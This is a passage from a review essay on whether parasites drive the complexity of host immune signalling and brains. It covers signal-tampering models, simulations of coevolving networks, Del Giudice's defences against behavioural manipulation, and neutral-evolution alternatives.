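A host might be safer from parasites that recombine often than from those that recombine occasionally. Occasional recombination may be especially useful to a parasite when the fitness landscape has several minor peaks. Chastain and colleagues suggest that such landscapes would delay parasites further by diverting them from one local peak to the next. But *Recombination and peak jumping* found that a population spread over several peaks can reach a higher one directly by recombining its genes, even at recombination rates as low as one in ten million. So a more rugged landscape would not necessarily protect the host better.

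Finally, a parasite may leave the signals alone and instead avoid triggering them or act on the machinery that carries out the response. The game includes neither option, because it lets the adversary change only the signals. Viruses that infect the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* show how this might work. Small differences in their tail proteins determine whether one of the bacterium's signalling defences responds to them. The same viruses carry three neighbouring genes, each of which alone helps them evade two signalling defences. In *Parasites lead to evolution of robustness against gene loss*, Salathé and Soyer (2008) simulated parasites attacking signalling networks and had to bar them from the network's first and last proteins, because the model's hosts could not escape such an attack.

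Another problem is that the model gives the control logic the cue as well as the signals, because the rules must compare a signal with the value the cue would normally produce to tell whether it has been altered. A host with reliable access to the cue could respond to it directly and ignore the signals. A more realistic host might compare the signals with one another, since a parasite that alters only some of them leaves an inconsistent pattern. Such comparisons could produce a similar valley, but the theorem does not cover them.

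### Hard to search and hard to read

Under the simple rules of the n-signal model, the parasite gains if it alters every signal and loses if it alters only some. A person who knows this can immediately plan a successful attack that alters all the signals at once, whereas an evolving population has to pass through the losing stages in which it alters only some.

A complex system may be hard to search, hard to read, or both. It is hard to search if an adversary trying variants blindly takes a very long time to find a profitable one. It is hard to read if someone with the full plans still cannot work out what it does. The n-signal rules are hard to search but easy to read, while an image classifier is easy to search but hard to read for an attacker who has its weights. The rules also have no equivalent of a cipher's secret key.

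An immunologist who does not have the plans and disables one signal at a time would see the same small effect in every experiment. Neither these experiments nor ones that changed two or three signals at once would reveal that altering all the signals together has the opposite effect. Rules of this kind could therefore be hard to discover by ordinary experiments, which gives some support to Chastain and colleagues' suggestion that defensive complexity would trouble immunologists as well as pathogens. But tracing the wiring would remove this difficulty, so if the immune system is still hard to follow once its wiring is known, something else must be responsible.

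### Conserved immune signals

Chastain and colleagues also offer genetic evidence. An arms race normally makes the genes on both sides change quickly. If defensive complexity stops parasites from subverting immune control, hosts have less need to keep changing their control systems, so the genes involved should change little over long periods.

Biologists estimate how selection has acted on a gene by comparing versions of it from different species. Some mutations change the protein the gene encodes and others don't. Mutations that change the protein are rare compared with the others under purifying selection, which removes most such changes, and unusually common when selection favours new versions of the protein.

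Some mammalian immune genes evolve quickly, including the MHC genes, whose proteins display fragments of microbes to immune cells, and the genes for antibodies. Chastain and colleagues contrast these with the cytokines that help determine which type of immune response the body mounts. Interferon-γ is under strong purifying selection. All but one of a large family of cytokines and their receptors have counterparts in both mice and humans, whose lineages separated about 75 million years ago. Interleukin-12 works similarly in chickens and mammals, and several searches for fast-evolving genes in mammals did not identify cytokines as a group.

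Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A gene's presence in both mice and humans does not show that it has changed slowly, nor does a group's absence from a list of fast-evolving genes show that its members are unusually stable. For interleukin-2, Chastain and colleagues cite a paper titled *Fast evolution of interleukin-2 in mammals and positive selection in ruminants*. This can be compatible with their description, because a gene can be under purifying selection in most lineages and still change faster than most genes. But interleukin-2 is a poor example of a signal that has stayed the same. More importantly, the model is about how the host combines its signals, and the rules for combining them could change even if the genes for the individual signals stayed the same.

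They consider two other explanations for the conservation. The first is that the system is so intricate that almost any mutation breaks it. They reject this because a fragile system would not cope with most pathogens as well as the immune system does. But an immune system could handle a wide range of pathogens and still break easily when a mutation alters its wiring. The second is that the control genes have not had enough time to diverge. They reject this because the MHC genes have diverged in the same time. This is a reasonable reply, but MHC proteins and antibodies have to match particular microbes, so we would expect them to change faster than internal signals under almost any theory.

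They do not consider a third explanation, that the control genes are pleiotropic, meaning that each affects several traits. A mutation in such a gene may improve one trait and damage another, so selection tends to remove it. Martin and Tate (2024), in *Pleiotropy alleviates the fitness costs associated with resource allocation trade-offs*, report that fruit-fly immune genes that also have a role in development are significantly more likely to be under purifying selection than other immune genes. Immune genes are also overrepresented among pleiotropic genes in humans. Pleiotropy would therefore keep the control genes stable whether or not parasites could easily exploit them.

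If defensive complexity keeps the signals stable, parasites should rarely succeed in exploiting them, but if pleiotropy does, the signals might be stable and still easy to exploit, like serotonin and dopamine, which many manipulative parasites act on. One test would be to compare signals that parasites attack equally often but that differ in whether partial tampering harms the parasite. The defensive-complexity hypothesis predicts that signals will be more conserved when partial tampering is harmful to the parasite. The 2012 papers contain no such comparison, and Chastain and colleagues wrote in the earlier version that the next step would be to separate defensive complexity from other factors.

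### Networks that evolve alongside parasites

The theorem takes the host's rules as given, so it doesn't show whether selection by parasites would produce rules like these. Salathé and Soyer let the hosts evolve as well.

Each simulated host has a network of proteins that can be active or inactive, and active proteins switch others on or off. One protein, the receptor, detects an outside signal, and another, the effector, produces the response. The founder network has four proteins, including these two, with random connections. A population of 1,000 identical hosts faces 1,000 parasites, each with a single gene that specifies which protein it attacks. The attack stops that protein, and any copies of it, from acting on the rest of the network. Hosts do best when their response stays close to the founder's, and parasites do best when they disturb it most. When a host reproduces, mutations can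 add, remove or adjust connections, and duplicate or delete proteins, with a maximum of ten proteins per network. Parasites mutate at twice the hosts' rate per gene.

Salathé and Soyer simulated evolution from 63 random founders for 2,000 generations at each of four levels of virulence, the fitness a host loses when a parasite disturbs its response. In 40% of the 284 runs, which included some repeats, the hosts never escaped the parasites. In the others, the hosts evolved networks that kept working when any one protein was blocked and also tolerated the loss of a gene.

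Higher virulence made robust networks rarer, although the researchers had expected it to favour them by making escape from parasites more valuable. At first most parasites attack the two proteins between the receptor and the effector, and nearly every mutant host still depends on those proteins. When virulence is high, the mutants die out before the host population can become diverse. When some diversity does arise, parasites with different targets can coexist, which reduces the pressure on each type of host and lets the population explore more kinds of network. Across the runs, the number of different networks in the population was strongly related to their robustness. Where hosts did escape under high virulence, their networks tended to be more robust than those that evolved under low virulence.

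Some hosts became robust by having spare copies of proteins or connections, and others by having connections arranged so that the network could do without any single part. To see which kind of robustness would last, Salathé and Soyer removed the parasites from some robust populations and let them evolve for another 2,000 generations, selecting only for the original response. Some populations lost nearly all their robustness as their networks shrank, because losing a spare protein barely affected fitness, so selection did not prevent it. Populations whose robustness came from the arrangement of connections kept both their networks and their robustness.

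They also ran ten of the founders without coevolving parasites. The table gives the average change in a host's fitness when it loses one protein, where 0 means no loss of fitness and −1 means a complete loss.

| What the networks evolved under | Average effect of losing one protein |
|---|---|
| Coevolving parasites | −0.35 |
| A toxin that disables one protein, with a new target every 200 generations | −0.45 |
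| The same, every 50 generations | −0.40 |
| The same, every generation | −0.38 |
| A change in the required response every 200 generations | −0.80 |
| The same, every 50 generations | −0.85 |
| Random mutation only, at the usual rate | −0.99 |
| Random mutation only, at ten times the usual rate | −0.97 |

Changing requirements and random mutation produced little or no robustness, but a toxin that does not evolve produced nearly as much as the parasites. Salathé and Soyer argue that parasites have a stronger and more lasting effect. Seven of ten runs with parasites reached an average effect of −0.3 or better, compared with three of ten with the toxin that changed every 50 generations. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time (two-sided exact test). They also report that robustness survived the removal of its cause in 57% of cases with parasites and 37.5% with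 the toxin. With only ten runs in each group, these percentages must be four of seven cases and three of eight, so they hardly differ.

The runs therefore show that networks become tolerant when something keeps disabling their proteins, whether or not it benefits. The parasites were also simpler than most of the manipulators described earlier. They only switch proteins off and benefit from any disturbance, so the simulation does not test whether hosts evolve defences against being steered. Shin and MacCarthy, in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, found that coevolution can also make gene networks more sensitive to disturbance.

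### Immune networks that stay switched on

Later simulations modelled immune defence more directly, with the parasite multiplying inside the host and the effector killing it. A host can keep the effector active all the time (constitutive defence) or activate it only on infection (inducible defence). Constitutive defence wastes energy, but inducible defence depends on signals that a parasite can disrupt.

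*Immune signaling networks* (2018) found that hosts facing a coevolving parasite that disrupts their signals evolved constitutive defences even where inducible ones would have been better in theory. Few networks were both inducible and robust to targeted disruption, and those that were consisted of many parallel pathways with few connections between them. The intermediate steps towards such networks were often vulnerable, which created a fitness valley that hosts could not cross. *Coevolutionary feedback elevates constitutive immune defence* also found that coevolving parasites push hosts towards constitutive defence, in a model of hosts with four proteins.

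This differs from the escape that Chastain and colleagues proposed. A host can protect itself by depending less on signals, because a parasite cannot tamper with a signal that the host does not use. Its defence is then easier to understand but uses more resources. A model of how cells regulate signalling pathways gives a partly similar result, in which coevolution with a pathogen removes a layer of control. In many pathways a protein produced late in the chain dampens an earlier step, which biologists call negative feedback. *How the Structure of Signaling Regulation Evolves* found that feedback acting late in the pathway evolves under most conditions, but that feedback acting on the receptor evolves only if the receptor and the pathogen do not coevolve.

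Martin and Tate (2023), in *Pleiotropy promotes the evolution of inducible immune responses*, asked how pleiotropic proteins change the outcome. Their hosts began with one detector, three signalling proteins and one effector. A parasite could raise or lower the activity of one signalling protein. In some populations, one signalling protein also had a function outside the immune network, so it either could not change its connections or mutated more slowly than the others. Martin and Tate ran each version 100 times for 500 generations, at infection risks of 10%, 50% and 90%. Unnecessary immune activity and having more than ten proteins both reduced a host's fitness.

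Without pleiotropy, the hosts' defences were mostly constitutive at every infection risk. The exception among the pleiotropic versions was the one in which a protein permanently suppressed the effector. At the two higher risks, hosts with this protein often evolved strongly inducible defences and were fitter than the rest. Martin and Tate argue that the suppression would have killed these hosts unless they evolved other connections to counteract it, and that these connections made an inducible response possible.

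Their results on complexity are mixed. As infection became more common, networks without pleiotropy gained proteins and separate paths from detector to effector, but the proportion of possible connections they used did not change. Removing one protein disturbed the response more in hosts that had evolved under frequent infection than in those that had evolved under rare infection. The larger networks were thus no more tolerant of losing a part. This is hard to reconcile with Salathé and Soyer's result, although the two models differ in how they measure tolerance and penalize hosts.

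In their 2024 model, Martin and Tate gave each host two networks, one for immunity and one for development. In half the populations the networks had separate effectors, and in the other half they shared one. When the two kinds of host evolved in isolation, those with separate effectors were usually fitter. When Martin and Tate put both kinds together, the hosts with a shared effector won in most conditions. The main exception was when development and infection happened at different times and resources were not permanently scarce, especially after a long period of separate evolution.

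Martin and Tate attribute the wins largely to robustness and to steadier fitness across the population. When infection struck during development, the hosts with a shared effector were less affected by the loss of a signalling protein. When infection came later, they were more robust if resources were scarce and less robust if resources were plentiful. In every condition their networks had a smaller share of the possible connections than those of the hosts with separate effectors, so in many of these runs the hosts with sparser networks were also more robust.

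### Whether the evolved networks are harder to read

These simulations counted the networks' proteins, connections and separate paths, and recorded what happened when one protein was missing. On these measures, parasites often make networks larger and more redundant, but there is little sign that parasites make them more tangled. None of the simulations measured how difficult the networks would be to understand.

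A duplicated protein does what the original does, so a reader who understands one understands both. Parallel pathways with few connections are also fairly easy to read, because a reader can study each separately. Martin and Tate note that the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* defends itself with such pathways, which communicate but can act independently. Some of Salathé and Soyer's networks can lose any one protein and still work because of how their connections are arranged. Their readability is the most doubtful, since their robustness does not come from any identifiable spare part. Even those networks have at most ten proteins, and a person with the diagram and the equations could compute what they do. Real immune systems are far larger, and the simulations cannot show whether the same pressures would produce something unreadable at that size.

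Redundancy does make one common way of studying a system less informative. Geneticists often find out what a gene does by disabling it and looking for a change. In a redundant network, disabling one gene changes nothing, so the experimenter may conclude that the gene does nothing. As with the n-signal rules, most of the difficulty is in discovering how the network is wired.

Redundancy also protects a host differently from the valley in the signal-tampering game, where partial tampering lowers the parasite's fitness. In a redundant network, partial tampering has almost no effect, so a parasite that survives by other means could carry the first alteration with little loss of fitness until the second arose. Using Weissman and colleagues' estimates for two mutations and the figures given earlier, the wait was about 3,000 generations when the first step barely reduced the parasite's fitness and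 about five million when it halved it. Salathé and Soyer's parasites could not build up alterations this way, because each of them could attack only one protein and its copies.

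## The hypothesis that parasites made brains complex

The simulated parasites in these models disrupted immune networks and small signalling pathways. In 2012, Read and Braithwaite asked whether parasites that manipulate behaviour have had a similar effect on the brain. Read had already raised the question in a book review, *Appreciating Parasites* (2008), by analogy with the hygiene hypothesis. According to that hypothesis, human immune systems evolved to cope with parasitic worms that dampen them, and they overreact now that many people have no worms. Read reasoned that parasites must also have kept probing the brain for ways to change behaviour. Some of the brain's complexity and redundancy might therefore be a defence, which might misfire in people who no longer carry the parasites.

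In a short afterword to a book chapter in 2012, Read and Braithwaite distinguished two ways a host can resist manipulation. It can kill the parasite, or it can counter the manipulation by making its control of behaviour harder to disturb or by adjusting to the disturbance. Immunologists study the first, but Read and Braithwaite wrote that "next to nothing is known" about the second. They expected neuroscientists to take up the subject soon. When Del Giudice published his paper seven years later, he knew of nobody who had. He searched the literature for features of nervous systems that could work as defences and sorted these candidates into four classes, but he did not claim to show that any of them evolved because of parasites.

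### Keeping parasites out and raising their costs

The simplest defence is to keep parasites and their products out of the brain. In vertebrates and some invertebrates, a barrier between the blood and the brain blocks many microbes. In mammals, transporters in the barrier also move dopamine, noradrenaline and GABA out of the brain but not into it, and expel many foreign substances. A parasite elsewhere in the body that released dopamine into the blood would therefore have trouble affecting the brain directly. Parasites can respond by using weak spots in the barrier. *Trypanosoma brucei*, the single-celled parasite that causes sleeping sickness, makes its host release immune signals that help immune cells cross into the brain, and it may cross by the same mechanism.

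Hosts can also change the molecules that microbes attach to. Some vertebrates make large amounts of the sugar Neu5Gc in most of their tissues but hardly any in the brain, and there is evidence that this protects the brain from bacterial toxins that bind to the sugar. Hosts can also make decoys. Some human white blood cells carry CEACAM3, a protein that resembles one bacteria use to enter cells, and they engulf bacteria that bind to it. The gene for CEACAM3 is among the fastest-evolving in the human genome, as we would expect if bacteria keep evolving to avoid the decoy. In the brain, a protein on nerve cells may act as a decoy for the rabies virus.

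A second class of defence forces a parasite to make more of a signalling substance to get the same effect. The host can have fewer or less sensitive receptors for the substance, or break it down faster. The host's own signalling then takes more resources too, but a large animal can spare them more easily than a microbe can. Parasites can divide the work by infecting a host in greater numbers, or they can get the host to produce the substance, as Toxoplasma does with dopamine. Some wasp larvae raise octopamine in caterpillars by slowing its breakdown. The jewel wasp does inject dopamine, but it is nearly as large as the cockroach and delivers the venom straight to the brain.

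Signals can also be poisonous. Some green algae use dopamine to repel grazing animals, and dopamine breaks down into compounds that damage proteins and DNA. Several neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that nerve cells use as signals, kill microbes. Del Giudice suggests that animals may have adopted such substances as signals partly because a parasite would harm itself by making them. This protection is incomplete, since toxoplasma lives inside nerve cells and increases their dopamine production.

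Neither class makes the brain much harder to understand, because a neuroscientist can study a signal that is poisonous or takes a lot of energy to make as easily as one that is harmless and takes little. The idea that parasites made brains hard to understand therefore depends mainly on how they changed the signals.

### Combined signals and pulses

Del Giudice applies Chastain and colleagues' argument to the brain, where a parasite may have to imitate a complicated code to control behaviour. Nervous systems use many signals. Animals have more than 100 neuropeptides and several hundred receptors for them. In crustaceans, over 30 substances modulate a small group of nerve cells that appears to control the pumping and filtering of food.

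Many nerve cells release several signalling substances together, which biologists call co-transmission. In the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, serotonin and a neuropeptide jointly control egg-laying, and the full behaviour requires both. To increase egg-laying, a parasite would have to supply the right mixture, perhaps at the right times.

Changing several substances is harder than raising one, but the exponential waiting time in Chastain and colleagues' theorem applies only if partial tampering makes the parasite worse off. If serotonin alone caused a little egg-laying, a parasite would benefit from the first step. If it caused none, the parasite would lose only the resources used to make it. Either case would produce a deep fitness valley only if making serotonin took a lot of resources or the serotonin had harmful side effects.

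Co-transmission would also be useful in an animal without parasites. Glutamate acts quickly and serotonin slowly, so a cell that releases both can affect behaviour on two timescales. In the same worm, glutamate starts the search for food, and a neuropeptide released with it later ends the search.

Many hormones reach their targets in pulses minutes or hours apart, a different kind of code in which the timing changes the effect. For example, the brain sends gonadotropin-releasing hormone (GnRH) to the pituitary gland to start a chain of signals that controls the testes and ovaries. Pulses of GnRH drive this chain, but a constant level suppresses it. Slower pulses favour the release of follicle-stimulating hormone from the pituitary, and faster ones favour luteinizing hormone. In female rats, two brief pulses of oestrogen a few hours apart affect behaviour as much as 24 hours of continuous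 exposure.

A parasite that leaked GnRH steadily into its host would therefore get the opposite of the normal effect. To imitate the pulses, a population of microbes would have to start and stop releasing the hormone together, at the right rate. Del Giudice considers pulsed codes difficult but not impossible to imitate, and notes that yeast and bacteria often use serotonin to synchronise with one another. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander therefore goes too far when he asserts, in the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe Your Zoloft Stopped Working*, that parasites cannot produce pulses because they cannot coordinate. *Mechanisms behind the Madness* describes fungi that make insects climb and bite onto plants with precise timing, but these fungi may be using the insect's own daily clock, which is easier than generating an hourly rhythm.

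The protection also works in only one direction. Constant GnRH suppresses reproduction, so a parasite that benefits from an infertile host would not need to imitate the pulses. The fluke that stops its snail host from laying eggs benefits in this way.

Pulses may also resist noise better than gradual changes in concentration, they can carry information in both their timing and their size, and some models suggest that they use less energy. They hinder scientists much less than they hinder microbes, because an endocrinologist can measure the rhythm and reproduce it with a device that releases the hormone in bursts. Pulses may therefore make a system harder to tamper with while leaving it fairly easy to understand.

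### Individual signatures and encryption

With individual signatures, each animal would have its own version of the code, such as a distinctive pulse rate or mixture of receptors and signalling substances. Microbes reproduce quickly, so a population living in one host might adapt to that host's version. But a parasite that needs a predator to eat its host can succeed or fail only once per host, however many times it has divided inside. Any adaptation to one host's version would also be less useful in the next host.

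Similar signatures occur elsewhere. The highly variable MHC proteins help the immune system tell the body's own cells from foreign ones. Some birds lay eggs with individual markings, which makes a cuckoo's egg easier to recognise, and some insect colonies have distinctive smells that help them detect intruders. In these cases, however, the host compares what it encounters with its own pattern. A private signalling code would require the cells that send and receive a signal to vary in matching ways, or the animal's own messages would fail. A parasite might also do well enough by manipulating only a third of its hosts.

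Del Giudice supports the idea with an argument by the evolutionary theorist David Krakauer that organisms use randomness as encryption. *Cryptographic Nature* (Krakauer, 2015) starts with competing strains that each have some information about how to get energy from their environment. If they can freely copy each other's information, they all end up equally well informed and none grows faster than the others, so natural selection has nothing to act on. A strain keeps its advantage only if it can prevent the others from copying its information.

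Krakauer compares this with the one-time pad, a cipher that nobody can break without the key. It adds a random key to a message one digit at a time, using only 0 and 1 and counting 1 + 1 as 0. The message 1011 and the key 0110 give 1101. An eavesdropper who sees 1101 learns nothing about the message, because every four-digit message has a key that would turn it into 1101, and all the keys are equally likely. Someone who has the key adds it to 1101 and gets 1011 back. The key must contain at least as much information as the message, so Krakauer concludes that an organism vulnerable to copying needs at least as much random information as useful information.

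The best biological example of randomness used against an adversary is a parasite's defence against its host. *Trypanosoma brucei* covers itself with a surface protein encoded by one of 1,000 to 2,000 genes. About once in every 100 cell generations, it switches to another gene at random, and one infection often includes more than 100 versions of the protein. The host's immune system learns to recognise some versions while others escape. This defence is well studied, but it randomises the parasite's coat, not a signalling code.

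Krakauer's other examples are less well supported. Ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, keep a scrambled copy of their genes for reproduction in one nucleus and unscrambled working copies in another. Krakauer favours the idea that the scrambling stops viruses from stealing the genes, but nobody knows what it is for, and a virus might take the working copies instead. Krakauer also suggests that much of the DNA that does not code for proteins serves as a key, which might help explain why some flowering plants have more than ten times as much DNA as any mammal. The usual explanation is that stretches of DNA copy themselves through the genome, and extra DNA can also persist through neutral evolution.

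Also, only perfect secrecy requires such a large key. Ordinary ciphers can protect long messages with short keys because they take too much work to break, and an organism needs only to make copying too difficult for its parasites. None of Krakauer's examples involves signalling between nerve cells.

Randomness also has drawbacks. In the model in *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (2019), hosts earn rewards by predicting their surroundings, and parasites take some of the reward. A host can make itself less predictable by acting partly at random, but this causes it to make mistakes. In one range of conditions, a moderate amount of randomness eliminated the parasites, though the hosts still earned less than they would have if there had never been parasites. In another range, the parasites survived however random the hosts were, so the hosts did best with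 no randomness. Signatures may therefore evolve only when parasites do serious harm and a little unpredictability is enough to stop them.

### Limiting the damage

The fourth class of defence, robustness, limits what a parasite can achieve once it interferes with the brain. Some of this robustness comes from redundancy. *C. elegans* has three types of temperature-sensing nerve cell for avoiding harmful heat, and can still escape it after losing one of them. Negative feedback also adds robustness, working like a thermostat. If a parasite raises serotonin, the brain may release less of its own or become less sensitive to it.

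Stronger feedback resists slow interference better, but it can become unstable when the disturbance is rapid, and it makes the animal less flexible. It also gives the parasite a new target, because interfering with the feedback loop's sensors can make the brain correct in the wrong direction.

Del Giudice suggests that some feedback may be more specialised. An unusually large correction could be a sign that something is tampering with a signal, and the brain might then rely less on that signal. Signs of infection elsewhere in the body could trigger similar precautions. The lethargy of a sick animal might also help by preventing a parasite from moving its host to a new place.

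If nearly every animal in a population carries a parasite that raises serotonin, the population might evolve a lower natural level to compensate. An uninfected animal would then have too little. Biologists call this evolved dependence. It is the brain's equivalent of the hygiene hypothesis that Read began with.

These defences also protect against strokes, poisons, seizures and harmful mutations. Salathé and Soyer's simulated networks also became robust when attacked by a toxin, so finding a robust system in a real brain would be weak evidence that parasites caused it.

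### Why small animals might be easier to control

Del Giudice proposes that elaborate manipulation by parasites occurs mostly in small, cold-blooded animals because they cannot support these defences. Small nerve cells produce more random activity and have less room for mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, so they cannot sustain rapid firing. Thin nerve fibres transmit information more slowly and less accurately. Low body temperature increases random activity, which limits how thin the fibres of cold-blooded animals can be. Insects save resources by controlling complex behaviour with a few "command" nerve cells, which may be easy targets.

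A larger, warmer brain can have more redundancy and more complicated signals. Del Giudice suggests that a large enough host could "outcompute" its parasites, which are too small to match the complexity of its brain. He cites the contrast between gammarids and rodents, but these hosts differ in so many other ways that it is at most weak evidence.

Rabies is a more serious problem. In dogs and other mammals, the virus increases saliva and causes aggressive biting, which passes it on. Dogs have large, warm brains, yet the virus can produce a coordinated change in their behaviour. Infected people also become agitated and afraid of water. Del Giudice regards their symptoms as a by-product, because people very rarely pass rabies to one another. He concedes, however, that the virus is the main evidence against the idea that human brains are too complex to manipulate.

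Apart from simple symptoms such as coughing, he finds no established example of a parasite that manipulates human behaviour to its own advantage. Some large studies have linked toxoplasma infection to self-harm in women, aggression or poorer performance on certain mental tests, but the results are scattered. Any real effect could be a by-product of what the parasite does to rodents.

The lack of human examples can be explained without strong defences. Few predators eat people today, and people live a long time, so a parasite that depended on a predator eating its human host would rarely reproduce. For the same reason, large mammals are less useful to many parasites than shrimp or mice. Researchers have also studied some hosts much more than others. *Host Manipulation by Parasites: A Look Back Before Moving Forward* (Poulin and Maure, 2015) reviewed research on worms that spread when a predator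 eats their host. Of 126 studies from a recent period, 39% used a single genus of small crustaceans, *Gammarus*. Researchers had tested only 26 of 138 combinations of host and parasite to see whether the altered behaviour increases predation.

*Comparing mechanisms of host manipulation* covers 55 parasite genera. Parasites of vertebrates mostly made their hosts react less to predators, while parasites of invertebrates more often brought their hosts into contact with predators. This fits the idea that vertebrates are harder for parasites to steer. But the comparison counted sluggish hosts as reacting less, and illness can make an animal sluggish without any manipulation.

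### Drugs that lose their effect

Psychiatric drugs change behaviour by altering signals in the brain, much as some parasites do. Antidepressants take weeks to work, and according to Del Giudice about 10% to 20% of patients suddenly lose the benefit after improving. The usual explanation is that the brain adjusts its receptors or other parts of the signalling pathway to counteract the drug. Del Giudice suggests that some of these adjustments may have evolved to detect and resist parasites, and that the brain responds to the drug as it would to a parasite. He adds that side effects such as loss of motivation may be costs of the same defence.

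Alexander found this attractive because it could explain why the brain is ready to resist months of constantly altered serotonin, when ordinary life rarely exposes it to anything similar. He also wondered whether individual signatures might explain why the same antidepressant helps one patient and makes another worse. But his Slate Star Codex post also contains the best objections to the theory. Alexander maintains that amphetamines keep raising dopamine and antipsychotics keep lowering its effects without much tolerance, although parasites would gain a great deal by controlling dopamine. Corticosteroid drugs likewise suppress the immune system reliably, although many parasites would benefit from doing the same.

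He also points out that living things regulate nearly everything about themselves, so the brain may counteract a drug because it counteracts any large change. A control system can correct for a disturbance it has never met before. A thermostat that turns down the heating on a warm day will also turn it down if someone holds a candle under it.

Del Giudice proposes combining drugs that act on different systems, as parasites often do, and delivering some drugs in pulses. The success of these methods would not distinguish between the explanations. If pulses worked better, for example, this might only mean that receptors recover between doses. Evidence that the brain resists a drug more strongly when there are signs of infection would distinguish between them better. Ordinary feedback should depend mainly on how much the drug changes the signal, whereas a defence against parasites might become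 stronger during inflammation. However, inflammation also alters serotonin and dopamine in other ways, so a study of this would need careful controls.

### What species comparisons could show

Complex signals allow finer control, pulses resist noise, and feedback keeps the body stable, so finding these mechanisms in an animal does not show that parasites shaped them. Some may also be old defences that no longer serve a purpose, for example if parasites switched to indirect methods long ago because the signals took too much energy to produce. Selection would tend to remove an easily reversible defence, such as a low number of receptors, but could leave one on which other functions had come to depend. Del Giudice calls such remnants "frozen" countermeasures. They are plausible, but they make the hypothesis harder to test unless it also predicts which defences should persist, because a defence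 could occur both in animals that face manipulation and in animals that no longer do.

Individual signatures are even harder to identify, because useful variation between animals would look very much like variation caused by imperfect development or harmless mutations. Removing the parasite could help to distinguish them. If the variation is a defence that otherwise reduces fitness, it should decline over the following generations. Birds whose ancestors escaped cuckoos and similar brood parasites quickly lost variability in their egg markings, and the hypothesis predicts the same pattern for signalling in the brain.

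The same reasoning suggests several comparisons between related species. Del Giudice proposes comparing receptor numbers and the rate at which signals break down in hosts that face different parasites. Hosts whose parasites release substances into the blood might have evolved stronger transport out of the brain. In ants and other insects with sterile workers, a colony can survive the loss of a few workers, so burdensome individual defences should be less common than in solitary relatives, at least against a rare parasite that does not spread through the nest. Tests of these predictions would be more informative if they accounted for body size, brain size and behavioural complexity.

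Researchers also need to know which parasites manipulate their hosts before comparing defences, and they disagree about how many do. Heil (2016), in *Host Manipulation by Parasites: Cases, Patterns, and Remaining Doubts*, says the frequency of manipulation is still an open question, and Doherty (2020), in *When fiction becomes fact*, argues that scientific papers have sensationalised manipulation. If manipulation were rare for most of evolutionary history, it could hardly have shaped brains in general.

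The closest comparison covers the effects of infection, not the host's defences. Li and Poulin (2025), in *Alteration of host gene and protein expression by manipulative parasites*, gathered studies of gene activity and protein levels in 23 host-parasite pairs. Genes or proteins involved in signalling between nerve cells changed in 17 of the pairs. The other affected functions varied widely, with no clear sign that unrelated parasites had evolved the same method of manipulating their hosts.

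Infection altered more gene functions in ants, bees and wasps than in other hosts. Li and Poulin suggest that these insects may have been associated with their parasites for longer or may be less resistant to genetic manipulation. Weaker resistance would fit Del Giudice's prediction about social insects, but the additional changes could also mean that the insects are responding more strongly to infection. The comparison cannot test his claim about large brains either, because most of the hosts were insects or crustaceans, with only one fish and one mammal.

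Evolution experiments could test more directly whether parasites drive brain complexity. In 2019 the biologist Hafer-Hahmann bred a parasitic flatworm for stronger or weaker manipulation of its host and found that this trait responded quickly to selection. Researchers could raise populations of a short-lived host with and without a manipulative parasite, then measure whether the exposed hosts evolve more complicated signals, stronger feedback or neither. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment or a comparison of the defences themselves across species.

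## Other explanations of biological complexity

Organisms may have become complex for reasons unrelated to adversaries, so an experiment that raised hosts with and without parasites would be worth running. Complexity may accumulate without any benefit. It may keep an organism working when its parts are unreliable and its surroundings change. It may also follow from protection itself, if well-protected parts tend to decay. Some researchers doubt that living things are as hard to understand as these explanations assume.

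### Complexity that benefits nobody

Krakauer suggested that ciliates scramble the reproductive copies of their genes to keep viruses from stealing them. Stoltzfus (2012), in *Constructive neutral evolution*, explains the same scrambling without an adversary. When a ciliate builds the nucleus that holds its working genes, it cuts unwanted stretches of DNA out of each gene and joins the remaining segments. In Stoltzfus's model, the cell's enzymes join ends that carry matching short sequences, so they would assemble the gene correctly even if a mutation changed the order of its segments. Such a mutation would be harmless and could spread by genetic drift, meaning chance differences in how many offspring individuals leave.

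Drift has no direction, but here there are far more ways to be scrambled than unscrambled. Six segments can be placed in 720 orders and each can face either way, which gives 46,080 arrangements. This counts each arrangement twice, once from each end, so there are 23,040 distinct arrangements, and only one is unscrambled. Stoltzfus compares this to the cables behind a desk, which get tangled when people move their printer and router around without looking underneath, even if every move improves the desk.

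Once a few genes are scrambled, the cell cannot read them without the joining enzymes, and selection removes mutants that lose these enzymes. Stoltzfus calls this kind of process constructive neutral evolution, where "neutral" means that the changes spread without raising fitness, even though selection later preserves the result. A single mutation could reverse a step by copying the unscrambled gene back into the reproductive nucleus, but steps towards more scrambling are much more common.

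Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021), in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, list many other features that could have arisen this way. One is the mitochondrial ribosome, which makes the few proteins encoded by a mitochondrion's own genes. In yeast it has 73 parts and serves seven genes, while in trypanosomes, the group that includes the sleeping sickness parasite, it has 126 parts and serves twelve. The extra parts most probably add nothing useful. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues concede that most of their examples are speculative and that the theory still lacks the mathematics that would make it easier to test.

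Lynch (2007), in *The frailty of adaptive hypotheses for the origins of organismal complexity*, applies similar reasoning to whole genomes. He argues that many features of genes, genomes and developmental pathways are difficult to explain without drift and mutation. Drift matters most in small populations. Take a population of N organisms that each carry one copy of every gene, and a mutation that lowers fitness by a small fraction s. Compared with a neutral mutation, its chance of spreading to the whole population is smaller by the factor

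2Ns / (e^(2Ns) − 1).

If an extra stretch of DNA reduces its carriers' fitness by a millionth, its chance of spreading through a population of 10,000 is 0.99 times that of a neutral change, so selection hardly hinders it. In a population of 100 million the factor is below 10⁻⁸⁰, and the addition practically never spreads. Species with small populations, including many animals and plants, should therefore accumulate additions that bacteria do not. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues note that the molecular machines of bacteria are indeed often streamlined. In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*, Lynch (2025) criticises physicists, chemists and geologists who present new laws of evolution without considering this body of theory.

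### A proton pump that gained a part

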